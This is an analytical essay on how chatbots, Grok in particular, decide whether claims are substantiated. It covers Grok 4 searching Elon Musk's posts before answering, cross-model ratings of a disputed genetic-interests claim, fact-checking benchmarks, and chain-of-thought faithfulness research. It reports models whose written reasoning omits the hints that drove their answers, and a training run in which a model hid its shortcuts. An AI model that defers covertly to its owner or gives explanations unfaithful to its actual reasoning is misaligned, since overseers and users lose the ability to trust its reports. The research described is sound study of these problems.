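A major practical advantage of letting the model decide is that it can assess a claim as soon as someone asks about it. People ask chatbots about obscure lawsuits, local elections and studies published that morning, and no expert body has ruled on most of these. A model with a search tool can read the studies and compare them with the exact wording of the claim. It can also be right when the authorities are wrong. In March 2020 the WHO stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. Aerosol specialists disputed this, but more than a year passed before the WHO's guidance plainly described airborne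 spread. A model that could only repeat the official position would have repeated the mistake until the WHO corrected it.

If the model decides, it is checking its own work. A popular model is likely to repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, whereas newspaper editors make different mistakes and readers can compare their papers. The model's analysis is also not independent in the way a second editor's is, because the company that trained it shaped how it weighs evidence.

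Expert consensus is usually a better guide where it exists. Many people with competing interests have tried to find fault with it, and someone who could not evaluate a single study can still find out what experts in the field think. Relying on it also makes it harder to lower the standard for a claim one likes, because the experts reached their position before anyone asked the question. Its main weakness is that it covers far fewer claims than people expect. Geneticists broadly agree on how human populations differ, but no scientific body has a position on whether film executives promote an ideology. Someone must also decide who the experts are, which is often in dispute.

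Outsiders can audit a list of named sources more easily than a model's judgement. If a developer tells its model to take crime figures only from the national statistics office, anyone can compare the answer with the published table. But whoever writes the list settles many disputes in advance. xAI made a choice of this kind when it told Grok to presume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, while giving it a tool for searching X, where anyone can post. A source that deserved its place on the list may also change later, as the CDC's page did. And a model can still overstate what an approved source establishes.

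The argument for letting the developer set the standard is accountability. Unlike a model, a company can publish its rule, measure whether the model follows it, and answer to customers and courts for the result. However, the developer often has an interest in the answers. Musk disliked an accurate answer Grok gave about political violence and promised to fix the model, which he could do without anyone's permission. A government customer also has an interest in the answers, even with no product to sell, because many contested claims are about what the government did.

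OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not train models to choose which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because this would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It is harder for a developer to avoid making judgments about facts. A model that answers questions about vaccines must treat some sources as better than others, and training will influence which ones, even if nobody at the company intended it.

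These ways of deciding are often combined. A developer can write a prompt that uses consensus as the standard and a source list to narrow the evidence. But the model still applies the standard to each claim, unless someone or something else checks the answer before users see it. Telling a model to "follow the scientific consensus" therefore does not by itself take the decision away from it.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

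A model may also consult an outside authority that nobody officially appointed. In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, several users noticed that the model looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, when he asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine.

In its visible reasoning, Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help because the question was controversial. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19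 posts, and Grok then answered "Israel".

Another user reported a run in which Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements, went through 40 web pages and answered "Palestine".

Willison concluded that xAI had probably not told Grok to consult Musk. Grok recited its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because its prompt named xAI as its maker and it had learned that Musk owns xAI. A recited prompt is imperfect evidence, because a company can add instructions that the model does not reveal, and training can create a habit without any instruction. But on 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. The company wrote that when users asked Grok what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself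 with the company". xAI had a motive to deny ordering this, though its account also fits the trace.

xAI's correction was the line about independent analysis, which also told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate change dealt with questions about Grok's own identity. Grok had been searching the web for its surname and finding the "MechaHitler" meme, so xAI told it to distrust outside sources on such questions and trust its "own knowledge and values".

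The correction is difficult to verify from outside. Users discovered the problem because they could see Grok's searches. The new line forbids Grok from relying on Musk's views, whether it searches for them or learned them in training. If the searches stop, Grok may have stopped deferring to Musk, or it may still be drawing on its training.

The episode is also an odd test of a rule requiring evidence, because evidence cannot substantiate a one-word declaration of support. Willison got a different response when he asked whom "one" should support. Grok exceeded the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a table with a column for each side's arguments and a third headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality". The third column defended Israel's "precision strikes" with a link to the website of Christians for Israel, an advocacy group. Grok had labelled its own summary "substantiated", and a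 reader would have to open the links to see how little support that label had.

### One disputed claim, rated by four companies' models

Willison and the other users had only a few runs. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, collected far more answers about a claim that scientists can assess. They started from a conversation on X in which Grok, asked about a European plan to extend a student exchange programme to North Africa, mentioned "native interests" and then cited Frank Salter. Salter's book *On Genetic Interests* is popular on the far right, but mainstream evolutionary biologists reject it.

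The researchers wrote three statements:

- **A disputed claim based on Salter.** It begins with evolved altruism towards relatives, extends this to large populations with common ancestry, and concludes that migration and mixing create pressure to preserve "the integrity of distinct populations".
- **An accepted claim.** It is a textbook description of natural selection.
- **A rejected claim.** It holds that children inherit what their parents acquired in life, so that parents who build muscle through exercise will have stronger children.

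The disputed claim stretches real ideas from evolutionary biology. Scarso and colleagues explain that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to the variation between them, so an ethnic group is not an enlarged family in any useful biological sense.

The researchers asked each model to act as an impartial scientific evaluator, to ignore political, moral and cultural considerations, and to reply with only a whole number from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). They tested more than 25 versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's GPT models, where possible through both the ordinary website and the API, which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. In the API runs, they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and repeated each question 20 to 30 times. They ran the website tests by hand, from two accounts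 per model.

The models answered in four rounds: two in late October and early November 2025, one on 23 and 24 November, and one in mid-February 2026. In every round they agreed on the easy statements, with average scores of 95 to 100 for the one about natural selection and 0 to 5 for the one about inherited muscles.

The models scored the disputed claim differently. In the late November round, two fast versions of Grok that answer without written reasoning gave it average scores of 70 and 75 by API, while models from the other three companies averaged between 15 and 45. Grok 3 and the original Grok 4 averaged 30 and 24, so only particular Grok versions scored it high, not xAI's models in general. The fast versions that reason before answering averaged 50 to 54, and their scores varied much more from run to run.

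Scarso and colleagues overstate the gap when they describe the Fast scores as two to five times higher than those of all other models. A Fast score of 70 is only about one and a half times Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 45, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 63 by API in the first round. Still, the Fast versions were clear outliers in late November, and xAI used them for the default Grok on X.

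That default changed over time. In the first round, Grok 4 on the web gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About two weeks later it gave 70 to 75 almost every time, while the API average for Grok 4 stayed at 25. xAI published no explanation, though on 7 November Musk had reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. By February the web version of Grok 4.1 Fast had fallen to an average of 5.5, while the API version still gave 75.

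| Model, February 2026 | Average by API | Average on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Thirteen of the 15 web runs gave 0 and the other two gave 40 and 42, so the mean of 5.5 does not represent a typical answer. In one run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a change of mind, partly because the reasoning versions on the same website gave moderate scores with explanations and never gave 0. That is plausible, but a 0 alone doesn't show whether Grok rejected the claim or failed to assess it.

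A few models declined to give a number. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs, on the ground that a score would lend scientific credibility to the statement's framing, but it gave 25 every time by API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused by API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response and report that it disappeared in later versions. That comparison is partly weak for Claude, because they tested Opus 4.5 only by API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. A refusal also leaves the reader without a verdict. A score of 15 with a sentence explaining where the argument fails would be more useful, but the instructions prohibited explanations.

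### Whether deployment settings decide the verdict

Scarso and colleagues conclude that a commercial model's stance on such claims depends on how it is deployed and is not a stable property of the model. By deployment they mean the system prompt, safety filters, choice of interface, silent updates and the routing of questions to different model versions. Their clearest example is Claude Opus 4.1, which was completely consistent within each interface but behaved differently between the two. The effect of reasoning also supports their conclusion, since the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of Grok 4 Fast averaged 54 and 70 by API in November, although xAI had said at release that both used the same underlying model.

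But many of the differences may come from the models themselves. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast received the same question through the same interface at the same temperature, and one averaged 24 while the other gave 70 every time. Differences in training could explain this gap even if system prompts had no effect. For five of the eight models in the February comparison, the web and API averages were less than 10 points apart.

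Even the November jump in the website's scores could be due to a change of model. After the jump, the scores almost exactly matched those the Fast versions gave by API later that month, so xAI may have started sending web users to a Fast version. Scarso and colleagues count routing as a deployment setting, and users would see a new verdict either way. But if xAI did reroute them, the stance would belong to the model, and xAI would have changed which model answered.

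The web comparison has a related problem, because companies don't always give a model the same name on their websites as in their APIs. In February, for instance, the web figure listed for Grok 4 came from a website mode called Grok Expert, for which the study gives no API version. If that match or the one for Grok 4.1 Fast is wrong, the web and API scores come from different models. The researchers also couldn't see whether the website used a different temperature or added search results.

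The study also tests only one contested claim, so it cannot show whether Grok's Fast versions are lenient towards all speculative biology or only towards arguments against immigration. A left-wing claim that also drew an unsupported conclusion from sound premises would have helped. So would a version of Salter's claim without the accepted ideas at the start, because a model that averages the parts of the statement will give it a higher score than one that judges whether the conclusion follows.

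A bare number makes this worse, because a score of 35 might mean that the evidence contradicts the claim, that there is too little evidence, or that half the claim is right. An evidence condition would treat these cases differently, since in the last one a model could still assert the half that is right. The scale also doesn't show what score each model would require before calling a claim well substantiated. Grok's 75 may not be approval, since nobody asked Grok whether 75 was enough.

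Despite these limits, the study gives some reason to doubt that naming an outside standard takes the decision away from the model. All the models received the same instruction to rate claims against scientific consensus. They agreed when the consensus was standard textbook material, but on the disputed claim their average ratings in late November ranged from 15 to 75. Each model had to work out what the consensus on that claim was, so the rating a user got depended on the model and settings the company had chosen.

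Only xAI can establish why its two interfaces disagreed, but outsiders could narrow down the possible causes. A researcher could send the question through the API twice, once alone and once with xAI's published web prompt before it. If adding the prompt lowered the score from 75 to near zero, that would be enough to explain the disagreement. If the score stayed at 75, the more likely causes would be a different model, another setting on the website, or unpublished instructions.

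## How accurately models judge whether evidence supports a claim

To test how accurately a model judges evidence, researchers usually use claims it has no evident reason to favour, such as that a summary matches a news article or that one protein activates another. A model that often misjudges these claims gives us little reason to trust its verdict on a politically charged one.

### Checking a text step by step

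The usual test format comes from two datasets, FEVER (2018) for general claims and SciFact (2020) for scientific ones. A program looks for evidence about a claim, then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applied this procedure to encyclopedia articles that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had written entirely from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, first extracted up to ten claims from each article. Each claim had to name its subject, make a single statement and avoid opinion or hedging. An article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush might yield one claim that he headed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development and another that he studied at Tufts University.

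Software then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording couldn't influence the results. It used the subject's Wikipedia page and, in a separate test of subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, up to three pages from a list of 133 approved websites. GPT-4.1 nano then compared each claim with the text it was given and chose a verdict.

For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the model judged 68.4% of the claims to be supported and 1.2% contradicted, and found insufficient evidence for the other 30.5%. A checker that could answer only "supported" or "unsupported" would have made nearly a third of the claims look false. A person then reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged 37 claims supported, 38 insufficient and 24 contradicted, so the model seems to have reported too many contradictions.

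How the checker splits a text also affects the result. Splitting Grok's reply about Hollywood would separate the fact about who runs the studios from the accusation. A checker that ignores opinions might then drop the accusation and pass the reply as fully supported. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead judges whole sentences, so one unsupported part makes the sentence unsupported.

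### What gets past an imperfect judge

A judge can pass an unsupported claim or block a supported one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common. As an invented example, suppose a model considers making 1,000 claims, 300 of which are unsupported. A judge blocks 85% of the unsupported claims, so 45 get through. It passes 90% of the 700 supported claims, or 630, and wrongly blocks the other 70. Of the 675 claims it passes, 45 (6.7%) are unsupported.

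The share of accepted claims that are unsupported depends heavily on how many unsupported claims the judge receives. If 600 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same judge would accept 450 claims, of which 90, or 20%, would be unsupported. A chatbot instructed to be provocative may well produce more unsupported claims than one that answers questions about geography, so an error rate measured on ordinary questions could be too low for it.

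Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured both kinds of mistake in GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model. They asked it whether a document supported each of 495 claims from 11 datasets, then compared its answers with human verdicts. Astra passed 28 of the 198 claims that people had marked unsupported (14.1%), which is close to the invented judge's rate. It also rejected 79 of the 297 claims that people had marked supported (about 27%).

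That is a high error rate for a leading model on a reading task, but the test gave Astra little room to reason. The prompt prohibited written reasoning, and Astra also did no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. A higher effort setting lowered the share of unsupported claims it passed, but only to 13.1%, and Astra still typically produced only about 21 tokens of reasoning, roughly one sentence. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, did not test a prompt that invited Astra to reason at length.

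### Larger models, repeated votes and assigned roles

A checker can fail because it found poor evidence or because it misread good evidence. To test only how well models read evidence, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four open models, which anyone can download, the same passages for each of 300 real-world claims. The passages included questions and answers that human annotators had collected for the claim, mixed with some questions and answers written for other claims. The models could also answer that the evidence conflicted. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning.

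| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Claims decided (any verdict except "insufficient") | Share of decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Small Qwen, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |
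| Small Qwen in assigned roles | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The smallest model got the most verdicts right. The larger Qwen model was right slightly more often when it gave an answer other than "insufficient", but it answered "insufficient" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smallest model. Human labelers judged the evidence insufficient for only 45 of the 300 claims, so answering "insufficient" this often lowered the larger model's score. It would have raised the score on a set where most claims lacked sufficient evidence.

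In the assigned-roles procedure, one copy of the model looked for quotations supporting or refuting the claim, and another looked for counter-evidence. A third judged what each quotation established without knowing which side had proposed it. Ordinary software then worked out the verdict or abstained. The procedure abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the small model had judged correctly alone. It worked better in combination with the small model, and using the procedure's verdict where it reached one and the small model's own judgment elsewhere got 195 claims right.

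Asking the small model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, got 196 right at a similar cost. Using a larger model or another company's model to judge the quotations made no clear difference. So when the evidence was fixed, assigning roles helped no more than asking repeatedly. Roles might help more when the models can search for new evidence, or when the models are stronger.

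Requiring two checkers to agree can reduce accuracy. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. The best, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each of the three verdicts equal weight. The researchers then added an older type of checker that reads one sentence at a time, and returned "insufficient" whenever the two disagreed. The score fell to 0.74 because the older checker often overturned correct verdicts.

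### Scientific claims and the search for evidence

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on claims from expert-maintained databases. On 406 molecular biology claims, the model's verdicts matched the experts' 60.3% of the time when it read one reference abstract per claim, but only 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts returned by a search.

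Agents that used the same model but could keep searching did much better. Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents, matched the experts on 83% and 86% of the claims from one of the two databases and on 74% of those from the other. This suggests many of the earlier errors came from too little evidence. The experts' labels also reflect the wider literature, so a model that reads one unrepresentative abstract correctly can still get the wrong answer.

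Models can judge claims less accurately with poor search results than with none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims. The model got 81.0% right when it saw only the claim, 38.1% with retrieved evidence and 87.3% with evidence chosen by human annotators. The sample is small, but Meta's older Llama 3.1 models were also less accurate with retrieved evidence on a larger set of climate claims from social media, where the search method found only about 6% of the relevant papers in its top five results.

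I would not read this drop simply as misjudgement.

If the retrieved passages don't settle a claim, "insufficient" is the correct verdict on them, but the scoring counts it as an error whenever the annotators' own evidence settled the claim. The high score without any evidence has a different problem, because the model may have remembered the answer or picked up hints from the claim's wording.

Leading models score much higher in some specialised systems. *SciTrue* (2026) combines several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and reached 96.2% on the development set of a scientific claim-checking contest. But the system used the fact that the contest's claims come in pairs, which a chatbot checking a single claim cannot do.

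Huang and colleagues tested a harder and more realistic task, checking sentences from long research reports against the wider literature. Their checker searches for documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details. It matched the benchmark's verdicts on 87.2% of claims with GPT-5 and 83.4% with the older GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 figure may be somewhat too high, because experts had revised the benchmark's verdicts after reading arguments from that same checker.

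### Four recurring errors

One common error is to treat a claim as refuted when the source doesn't mention it. Suppose a model checks the claim that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B against an abstract about the star that never mentions this planet. The abstract doesn't contradict the claim, so the correct verdict is "insufficient". Ai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned too many refutations in such cases, both with one reference abstract and with five retrieved ones. Under an evidence condition, this error does little harm if the model says nothing about the claim, but it does real harm if the model says the claim is false.

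A model may also fill gaps in the evidence from memory. Suppose a news report quotes "the prime minister" without naming them, and the claim names the person who held the office last year. A model that remembers last year's prime minister may judge the claim supported, although the report doesn't support it and someone else may now hold the office. The datasets that Do Rosario and Atef used count such a claim as unsupported even if it is true. A model's memory is often right, as Opus 4.8's score without evidence suggests, but a reader can't inspect it.

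Models also miss qualifiers and numbers. For example, a study might find that an app helped adults learn vocabulary over eight weeks, which is weaker than the claim that it helps people learn languages. When Huang and colleagues tested one research agent with GPT-4.1, it recognised 98.9% of the supported claims, but a third of the claims it approved were unsupported. Their own checker, which asks about details, recognised 88.2% of the supported claims with the same model, but only about one in seven of the claims it approved was unsupported.

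The fourth error is preferring a passage that closely matches the question over one from a better source. Someone who asks whether a supplement cures insomnia may get a shop's page with that exact title and a medical review that discusses the supplement in one paragraph. Alexander Wan and colleagues, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), found that models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are now old, and newer experiments have looked more directly at sources.

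### Which sources models trust

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and sources were fictional, so the models could not rely on memory or on the reputation of a real newspaper. The researchers measured how much attributing the tables to different sources shifted each model's answer.

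Most models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This is a reasonable starting point, although the CDC's page on vaccines and autism shows that an official source can be unreliable.

Repetition easily overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, every model moved towards it and away from the government's table. Yet when two different users supported a table that appeared only once, the models mostly kept their preference for the government. They gave more weight to repeated text than to a second user's support, even though the second user is better evidence. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original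 ranking. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The models' stated preferences were also unreliable. Schuster and colleagues asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

These experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025 without letting them write out their reasoning, so newer models may be less influenced by repetition. The result still matters for a chatbot that searches X, where thousands of accounts can copy the same sentence within an hour. Unless the software removes the copies, a rumour could look better supported to the chatbot than a single official correction.

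### Noticing that the evidence is missing

Schuster and colleagues showed models two unattributed tables that disagreed, with no basis for choosing between them. When they added the option "Can't be answered", only one of the 13 models, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it a probability above 50% on average. Eight models gave it less than 10%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

Newer open models did better when Pavlíček and colleagues removed the useful evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The procedures they tested this way reached a verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model could have learned the answer in training or a stray passage could be relevant. The larger Qwen model's main problem was answering "insufficient" too often. With the useful evidence present, it gave that answer on 113 of the 255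 claims that human annotators had placed in another category.

Commercial models also differ a great deal. Ai and colleagues asked two of them to judge claims from memory. In three of the five datasets, they had first removed the claims that a model could answer without searching. On the nuclear physics claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 7% and was right on 31%, so it gave a wrong verdict on more than 60%. On the astronomy claims, Sonnet abstained 89% of the time and Flash 3%.

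A newer Google model is more cautious, at least on one kind of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested could recall winning lottery numbers from before about 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer, while the others gave wrong numbers. Lottery questions are easy to decline because a model has no plausible way to work out the answer. With a half-supported claim about crime, it has much more information on which to base a confident reply.

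### Grok's verdicts on X

X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival bot, from February to September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so the verdict depended partly on where someone asked, as it did with Scarso and colleagues' ratings.

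*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites later figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure, Grok was almost as good as another professional, but the measure can't show much more because the professionals disagreed on about four posts in ten.

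Wack and Warren's own data come from January and February 2026. Grok gave no verdict on only 2.1% of the posts it answered, though it called another 20% mixed. They had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Excluding claims Perplexity could not resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The two bots may have read the same web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

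Readers often had no way to check the verdict. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

War is a harder test, because new claims spread before anyone has reliable evidence. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts in June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed Grok replies from the 2026 conflict in the Middle East that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Grok missed some manipulated material, but in other cases it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. Citing them is sensible, but it shows that Grok can find a good verdict, which is easier than weighing the evidence for a claim that nobody has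 checked yet.

### Disagreeing about the evidence or about the standard

Two judges can read a document the same way and still give different verdicts because one demands more support. If this were their only difference, the lenient judge would approve every claim that the strict one approved, plus some others. So if the strict judge approves a claim that the lenient one rejects, they must disagree about the evidence itself.

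Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The two had almost the same overall score but disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims. The published counts imply that Jev alone approved 59 of these and Astra alone approved 16. A stricter standard at Astra could explain why it rejected the 59 claims that Jev approved, but not why it approved 16 that Jev rejected.

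*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found a similar pattern when two checkers assessed 2,000 claims written by Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a language model flagged 11.0%. MiniCheck flagged most of the claims that the language model flagged (8.7% of the total), but it passed the other 2.3%, so the two checkers differ in more than strictness. A report that used only one of them could put the share of unsupported claims at about one in nine or more than one in four, depending on the checker.

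Human labels can settle some of these disagreements. If a figure is 12% in the document but 21% in the claim, careful annotators will agree, and a model that passes the claim is wrong. Researchers can also use labels to compare how often models approve unsupported claims on the same documents. But labels are much less reliable near the boundaries between verdicts. When Usmanova and colleagues had two people relabel a sample of errors, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The distinction between "contradicted" and "insufficient" often caused difficulty.

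Some apparent model errors come from wrong labels or from examples with no clear answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used models to flag doubtful examples in several benchmarks, which people then reviewed. Reviewers found 159 ambiguous examples and 68 clear model errors. After Huang and colleagues examined the cases where their checker disagreed with SciFact's labels, they raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. However, rechecking only the disagreements tends to raise a model's score, because it misses cases where the model and the label are both wrong.

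Expertise alone doesn't guarantee good labels. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, which included 143 hidden test claims with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143, so someone who called every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and arguments from successive AI checkers. In the published breakdown, specialists who had been wrong accepted a correct checker's verdict about four times in five, but the review never fixed an error when the specialist and the checker had both been wrong.

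Even perfectly accurate labels would not settle how much evidence a claim needs to count as well substantiated. The annotators judged evidence under rules that researchers gave them, and "supported" may mean only that one document states the claim. A developer who wants to require two independent studies, or stronger evidence for an accusation than for a date, has to write that rule and collect labels that follow it. xAI published no such rule for Grok, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often Grok applied its standard correctly.

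## Whether the judgement of evidence governs the answer or is written afterwards

A model can judge the evidence accurately and still give an answer that doesn't depend on that judgement, and a reader can't easily tell when this happens. If a chatbot writes three paragraphs weighing a report on speed cameras and then says the cameras reduced deaths, the paragraphs look the same whether they led to the claim or were written to fit it.

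### Faithfulness, rationalization and plain error

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set several requirements for this. Replacing a written step with its opposite must change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the written steps and not on some unstated motive. The reasoning must also disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They treat sound logic as desirable but not strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately.

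A model's explanation can be unfaithful because it justifies an answer the model settled on other grounds, which is called post-hoc rationalization. A model can also misdescribe a sound process. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the network did ordinary addition, while another part used something like a remembered table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

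Rationalization is different from plain error. A student who drops a minus sign and shows all her working gets the wrong answer but accurately reports how she reached it. Haiku's answer was correct, but its explanation didn't reflect how it got there. Tests that only compare a model's verdicts on whether claims are supported with the correct verdicts therefore can't detect rationalization, and researchers have had to design other experiments to find it.

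### Planting a hint

Most of these experiments build on two papers from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts and looked for them in the explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt was different. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin's team used a subtler cue, arranging the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy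 by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the largest test of this kind on open models. Twelve reasoning models answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%. Young was extending an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's size affected how often it mentioned the hint less than its family and training method did.

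How often the models mentioned a hint also depended on its type. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that suggested an answer for the model to agree with (53.9%). Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In a keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only a short reply from Grok on X would usually not learn that the reasoning had mentioned a hint.

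These percentages are inexact because they depend on how someone decides whether a passage mentions the hint. Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. A five-point difference between two models therefore means little, but the difference between 40% and 90% is probably real.

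Developers can't fix the problem simply by punishing bad reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on the written reasoning made a model mention its shortcuts less often and take more of them silently.

### Whether leaving out the hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. A network performs a huge number of calculations at once, so any account in ordinary sentences leaves most of them out. In three small models, the standard hint test classified at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the share of answers that changed was above 20% in many comparisons and reached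 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it even though it never mentioned the hint.

They also sampled many replies to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. The other two models did so for less than 50%. For hints placed in the prompt's formatting, extra attempts made almost no difference for any model. The improvement with the professor hint suggests that some omissions depend on chance and space. But a user normally gets only one reply, which may omit the hint even if another attempt would have mentioned it.

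Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to recall facts that favour option A, which then lead it to answer A. This reasoning would be faithful in the sense that the facts produced the answer, but it would give little assurance that an evidence condition is met, because the hint would have selected which facts the model considered.

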